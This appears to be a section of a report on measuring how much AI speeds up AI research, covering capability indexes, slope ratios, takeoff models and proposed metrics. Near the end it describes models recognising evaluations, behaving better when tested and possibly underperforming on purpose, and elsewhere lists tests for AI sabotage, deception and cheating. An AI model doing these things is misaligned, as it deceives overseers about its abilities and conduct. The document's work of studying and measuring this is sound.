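The remaining explanations are spending and difficulty, which are hard to separate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If nobody spends a similar amount on chess programs, there would be more discoveries in security even if AI were equally good at both. Giving the same model the same budget in every field would separate the two explanations.

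Fields also differ in how many discoveries remain within reach. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody has looked for, whereas experts have been improving the chess engine Stockfish for over a decade. This difference would explain why optimisation lags even though a computer can score most of its results, which normally suits AI.

All of these series come from fields where checking a result is fairly easy. Physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work on its quality, and METR found no single measure that could be tracked in the same way for their fields. The acceleration in vulnerability discovery and mathematics therefore doesn't show how fast the rest of science is moving.

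### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tracks progress in AI research with a single series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, but the index can continue as long as people keep adding harder tests.

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on the same scale. In a common version of the method, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

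1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a = 0.2. A model with ability 150 then has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 150, an 88% chance at difficulty 140 and a 12% chance at difficulty 160. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so every model doesn't have to take every test. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the size of a point.

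According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, which are not trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the trend had really changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

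The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks, did not accelerate. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics.

AI did little AI research in 2024, so people presumably deserve most of the credit for reasoning models. This means that a human advance largely explains why progress in AI, by one measure, more than doubled in speed. A human advance could also cause a later doubling.

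### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to look for signs that AI is speeding up its research. It adds hundreds of internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic takes only models that set a new high, splits the series at one of them and fits a straight line to each part. Then

slope ratio = late slope / early slope.

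A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before. In April 2026, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. A set of notes on the system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes behind them:

| Model at which the series splits | Early slope, points a year | Late slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
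| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The largest ratio is the least reliable, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out only two months apart. If one model scores 8 points more than another from two months earlier, the slope is 48 points a year. A 3-point error in either score would change the slope to 30 or 66. Errors of that size are likely, since most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks an even larger source of uncertainty.

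A single jump in scores can also raise a slope ratio even if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, jump once by 6 points and then continue to rise at the same rate. Four months after the jump, the total gain is 11 points, which is a rate of 33 a year and a ratio of 2.2. The ratio falls to 1.4 after a year and 1.2 after two years. Scores from later models are therefore needed to tell whether the slope has changed.

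The scores of Anthropic's next models seemed to fit a single jump better than compounding gains. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, also released as Fable 5, a score of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic would have expected it to be further above the line if AI-driven gains were compounding. In September, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 and concluded that Mythos Preview's jump had probably been "a one-time event". These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds data, and between June and September this alone lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.29 to 159.46.

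The November models fit this interpretation less well. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on the public index. Fable 5 had scored about 162.5 in June, so a continued rise of 14 points a year would have put the record at about 168 by November. Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, so the rise was not confined to Anthropic's models.

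Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found an acceleration in Anthropic's own index. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

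The public index gives a rough check. The record score rose from about 137 in September 2024 to 150 in October 2025, or 13 points a year, and then to 174 in November 2026, or 22 points a year. The rate for the whole industry therefore increased by a factor of about 1.7. This estimate depends on only three scores, but it includes models that came out after METR finished its work.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A ratio of 1.9 also assumes that one point represents the same amount of progress at 170 as at 140, which is a convention of the scale.

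### From a bend to its cause

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations for Mythos Preview's high score: it could be a fluke, perhaps with some catching up by Anthropic; it could be the result of an unusually large training run; AI might have learned general skills that help with all long tasks; or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a company cannot keep increasing model size at that rate.

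Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI. In interviews, the people behind the advances it could identify said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic also said that the slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. It added that its staff's fourfold uplift was too small to double overall progress, and that early claims of major AI contributions had proved weaker when examined.

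The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are the hardest to substantiate in public because the advances are secret. They may also miss part of AI's effect. For example, a researcher might have an idea without AI but be able to test it in March instead of June because Claude had written the code for 20 earlier experiments. The researcher could truthfully call the idea human, even though the model that used it would have been worse or finished later without AI.

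METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration refers to a more recent period than the initial acceleration in late 2025, which METR thought other causes had probably influenced. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. That would rule out the simplest version of Todd's explanation, which is that a larger training run caused it. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from weighing METR's reasons against the interviews.

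### What an AI-attributable doubling requires

Anthropic needs to know what caused the bend in the trend because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research sped up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. In its system cards, Anthropic tests for this speedup by looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

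According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the policy requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The choice of baseline strongly affects whether progress counts as doubled. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. With a baseline of 6, progress would have counted as doubled since 2024. Using the fastest earlier rate, 14, avoids this, but progress must then reach about 28 points a year to count as doubled.

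An "AI-attributable" doubling of the pace can mean strictly that AI alone doubled it, or more loosely that the pace doubled and AI is a plausible main cause. METR estimates that the pace is 1.9 times its old value and guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to only 1.72 times its old value (80% of 0.9 is 0.72). If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total would have to reach 2.25 to meet the strict definition. The loose definition requires a total of only 2, which is close to METR's estimate and within its confidence interval.

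This ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra reports that the company said in the filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's 1.9 in objecting to the company's decision a few days later that its newest model did not cross the threshold. The objection has some force, because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. In September, the company warned that its indicators lag and could miss a very recent acceleration.

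An actual doubling would require a much larger speedup for researchers. Cotra's calculation, like Redwood Research's, assumes that faster researchers speed up improvements in AI's methods but not the growth of its training runs. If methods account for half of progress and training compute for the other half, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If methods account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. If the rate at which methods improve depends on labour and compute with exponents of one half each, labour must speed up by the square of these factors, which is 9 times in the first case and about 6 in the second.

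For a smaller overall acceleration, Cotra estimates that the required uplift is 4 to 9 times when the faster pace begins. Sustaining that pace requires more uplift, because researchers use up the easier improvements sooner while the number of people grows no faster than before. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift would now have to be about 10 times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

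These figures conflict with Anthropic's estimate in April that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift. If that estimate were correct, a twelvefold uplift could not have doubled the pace, and AI could not account for most of the acceleration that METR measured. Either compute limits Anthropic's research less than the company thought in April, or METR overestimates AI's contribution.

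## Which measures a takeoff forecast needs

Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research so far are only a starting point for forecasting a takeoff. A forecaster also needs to know how the speed-up will change as models improve, and whether it can keep growing even if the supply of researchers and chips stops growing.

### The progress multiplier in forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI takes over the software side of AI research, such as finding better algorithms and training methods. Its progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, researchers make as much progress in two weeks as they would make in three without AI. The model treats growth in computing power separately.

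The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group calls this AI an Automated Coder. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The multiplier works the same way in all three stages. AI's coding and research taste affect how fast software improves. Software and training compute determine how capable the next models are, and those models do more of the research.

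Forecasts are very sensitive to the multiplier. The 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups from partial automation. New data on AI's abilities moved the date less.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a formula for the same step:

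rate of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute and S is the efficiency of existing software. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so labour on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If α is ½, automating 90% of tasks makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it ten times as fast.

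### Forecasting from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project used to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive mainly by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. Time horizons are easier to measure, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

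The simplest version of the new method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing either of the first two estimates moves the date a lot:

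| Coding uplift now | Doubling time of the extra speed | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 34 months |

The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys. The forecasters read these as showing coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of respect for colleagues' judgement. Small errors in the early surveys matter because the extra speed was so small then. If the first survey result was 1.5, the productivity gain that Anthropic reported for August 2025, the doubling time before these adjustments would be 2.7 months instead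 of two.

The forecasters argue that staff optimism would distort the doubling time only if that optimism had grown. It may have grown, because Anthropic polled its staff about Mythos Preview while they were still forming their first impressions of it.

### When faster research sustains itself

A multiplier above 1 doesn't guarantee a takeoff, because improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI would more than make up for this. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow ever faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. It requires that

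return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much training compute to reach the same level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three terms as follows:

- The return to research is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
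- The capability gained from efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula.
- The effort gained from capability is how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this directly, but it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, to satisfy the condition.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

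Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and use the fourfold uplift that staff later reported as the endpoint. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and 9% per point compounded over 16 points gives a fourfold gain.

The table compares this estimate with a hypothetical gain of 25% per point. It assumes that the last doubling of efficiency took 12 months, that twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast, and that people and compute stay fixed.

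| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | 9% | 25% |
| ECI points gained from doubling efficiency | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Resulting research effort, relative to before | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Time taken by the next two doublings | 16 months, then 22 | 9 months, then 6 |

Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. In the first case, effort rises by only half with each doubling, so progress slows down. In the second, effort more than doubles, so progress speeds up.

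The 9% could be too high, because staff probably overestimated their uplift and research also needs compute. Redwood Research uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour, at which a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by a factor of 2.1, or 5% per point. The fourfold figure is also for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity doubled over the first 14 points and doubled again over the last two, the average would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last two would be 41% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. In a note on the paper, they call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

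Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress. If AI is good only at optimising the low-level programs that run on chips, and those programs already reach half of their maximum possible speed, AI can at most double their speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents are said to take only the low-hanging fruit.

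Acceleration could also be limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A capability index made up mostly of such tasks would then rise faster and faster while AI improved at its old pace on other tasks.

### Effective compute and a threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey about the chance of a very large acceleration. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines more training compute with better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines the increase between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective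 compute rose fourfold.

The survey asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This threefold acceleration would cube the yearly growth factor, not just triple it. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

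Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20%. Ten "superforecasters", who have strong records in general forecasting competitions, gave 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would rise only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Neither group thought that beating people on day-long research tasks would be informative, because many already expected this by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a separate expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

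Eighteen people are too few for precise estimates, and the outcome would be hard to judge. METR proposed that a hypothetical panel of experts compare the economic value of two very different models to decide when they perform equally well. Effective compute could also accelerate because companies spent more on chips, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution. Both groups thought spending was unlikely to cause an acceleration and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training. The last two-year period that could satisfy the definition begins in January 2027.

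### GovAI's 14 metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The last column of the table shows whether each metric relates to the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress or human oversight of the research.

| Metric | What it records | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | AI's scores on AI research tasks | Extent, progress |
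| 2. Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 3. Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company detects | Oversight |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Oversight |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Extent, progress |
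| 6. Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity gains | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Extent, oversight |
| 8. Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity | Extent, oversight |
| 9. Defects | Share of AI's work that has faults, by level of review | Oversight |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Oversight |
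| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 12. Compute by use | Compute spent on training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Extent |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Extent |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Extent, oversight |

Only five of the 14 measures bear on the pace of progress, and the others can rise without progress speeding up. Even the team comparisons don't measure the pace directly. If AI alone beats both people and mixed teams, people may no longer add much to that kind of task. But AI could outperform people on well-defined tasks while choosing the next question still held up research. Results from different years are also hard to compare, because the human participants differ in skill.

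To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest using software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code to instructing AI and reviewing its work would be strong evidence of automation, but not of faster research. Someone who used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and now spends 20 hours correcting an agent's code may finish no more experiments than before. The software would also miss time spent thinking away from the screen.

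Researcher headcount is an ambiguous sign of how much AI contributes, whether it rises or falls. Companies might need fewer researchers if AI does most of the work, but they might also cut staff because they are short of funding. Before full automation, AI can make each remaining human task more valuable, so a company may hire more people while it automates. A wider gap between the best and the typical researcher could be another sign, if some people use AI much better than others.

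A breakdown of compute by use would show whether a company is moving computing power to its own agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to nearly all of OpenAI's research compute. It could also rise because agents produce more text, with no gain in research.

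Capital share is easy to calculate from company accounts. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 60%. If it doubles its compute spending to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 75% even if AI does no additional research. Higher chip prices would also raise the share.

### CSET's indicators

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the same problem in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting indicators and marks those that seem especially easy to collect or especially valuable. Three have both marks: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of how fast AI research is advancing, and researchers' impressions.

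GovAI and CSET disagree most about whether to track spending and staffing. Chan and colleagues at GovAI recommend that companies track headcount and capital share, partly because these are relatively easy to compile. Toner and colleagues at CSET rate neither spending nor employment patterns as especially easy or valuable to track, and warn that a company might sideline its researchers before it changed its hiring. CSET's view seems better for forecasting, since both measures change late and for many reasons besides AI.

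CSET's list also includes some useful indicators missing from GovAI's. One is the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Another is the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. This would measure AI's contribution to progress better than the share of code AI writes, but companies would have to agree on what first authorship requires.

### Comparing the candidates

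A measure is most useful for forecasting if it is close to the progress multiplier, gives early warning, is hard to game and can be checked by outsiders. No candidate does well on all four.

| Measure | Closeness to the multiplier | Early warning | Resistance to gaming | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | High, given an estimate of progress without AI | Low | Medium: depends on the benchmarks | Partly: many companies keep training compute secret |
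| Team comparisons | Medium: only for the chosen tasks | Medium | Medium: depends on the tasks | Yes, if they run the trial |
| Staff estimates of value | Medium | Medium | Low | Only if they run the survey |
| Researcher time | Low | Medium | Medium | Only with internal access |
| Compute by use | Low | Medium | Medium | Roughly, from spending |
| Capital share | Low | Low | Medium | Roughly, from public accounts |
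| Headcount | Low | Low | High | Mostly, from public profiles |
| Capability evaluations | Low | High | Low | Yes, for models they can use |

Compute efficiency is the best measure of whether software progress has sped up, but it records progress only after it has happened and doesn't identify the cause. It can also seem to improve when a training run is bigger, because some algorithms help more at larger scales.

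A RAND report drafted mainly by language models, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), identifies AI's acceleration of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It recommends that companies track this acceleration internally in a standard format, because outsiders' inferences would be far less reliable. It also suggests triggers for revising long-range forecasts, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. But this threshold measures the share of work automated rather than the resulting speedup, and automating half of the work at most doubles its speed.

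The feedback condition requires a measure of how much research productivity rises with each point of capability, and neither list includes one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. A trial comparing two models one point apart would probably fail, because it would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, and the confidence interval for the 47 new developers in METR's follow-up trial was 24 percentage points wide.

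Comparing two models ten points apart would be easier. If each point raises productivity by 9%, the newer model would make people 2.4 times as productive as the older one would, and if each point raises it by 15%, four times. Given recent rates of progress, the older model would be about six to nine months old, so few participants would refuse to use it. The trial would still have to include choosing and interpreting experiments, because a gain in coding alone would overstate the gain in research.

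### Capability evaluations as early warning

Capability evaluations give the earliest warning because AI must be able to do a task before companies can delegate it. They can also change forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how one forecaster raised their probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and came to expect much stronger results on very large, easy-to-check programming tasks.

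High scores can still overstate how useful AI is. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests.

Evaluations also become harder to interpret as models learn to recognise them. In November 2026, METR reported on 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This affects alignment tests most directly, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test it recognised, which would delay the warning.

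Existing evaluations are weakest for the abilities that matter most to a takeoff. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels.

### What better data would change

People who expect a takeoff and people who don't could interpret the same data differently. Toner and colleagues describe several ways that workshop participants pictured automation. In the first, AI automates a growing share of the research, and each improvement makes the next one faster. In the second, automation spreads just as widely, but the extra effort yields too few improvements to sustain the acceleration. In the third, a few tasks that AI can't do hold back everything else. In the fourth, people keep finding new tasks that only they can do.

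All four can produce rising automation and faster coding early on. People who expect rapid progress see the tasks AI fails as temporary obstacles, while sceptics see the tasks it has mastered as unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance.

Some data would still help with particular bottlenecks, such as compute. Those who expect compute to remain the limit think more or better AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* could not settle this from company data. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers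 expected 5% more progress from doubling researchers but 60% more from doubling compute, further automation would achieve little without more chips. Answers of 40% for each would suggest a weaker compute bottleneck.

Plentiful compute might not be enough for runaway progress either. Limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay it even after AI has automated the work, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. When one experiment depends on the result of another, even a million automated researchers have to wait for that result. To forecast this delay, records of how long such series of experiments take would be more useful than the number of agents.

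Others expect research judgement to be the lasting bottleneck. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding matters less and less once experiments use up the available compute. Research taste then becomes the main source of faster progress because it gets more out of each experiment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, though on tasks with answers that the testers could verify. The work of researchers at AI companies is closer to judging weak evidence on open-ended questions, and the two agents whose papers NeurIPS authors graded in 2026 failed at that.

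If judgement is the last bottleneck, most measures will change too late. As Chan and colleagues point out, automating the choice of research direction could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measured extent of automation. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung of their ladder to the next, which would give some evidence of when it will reach the top.
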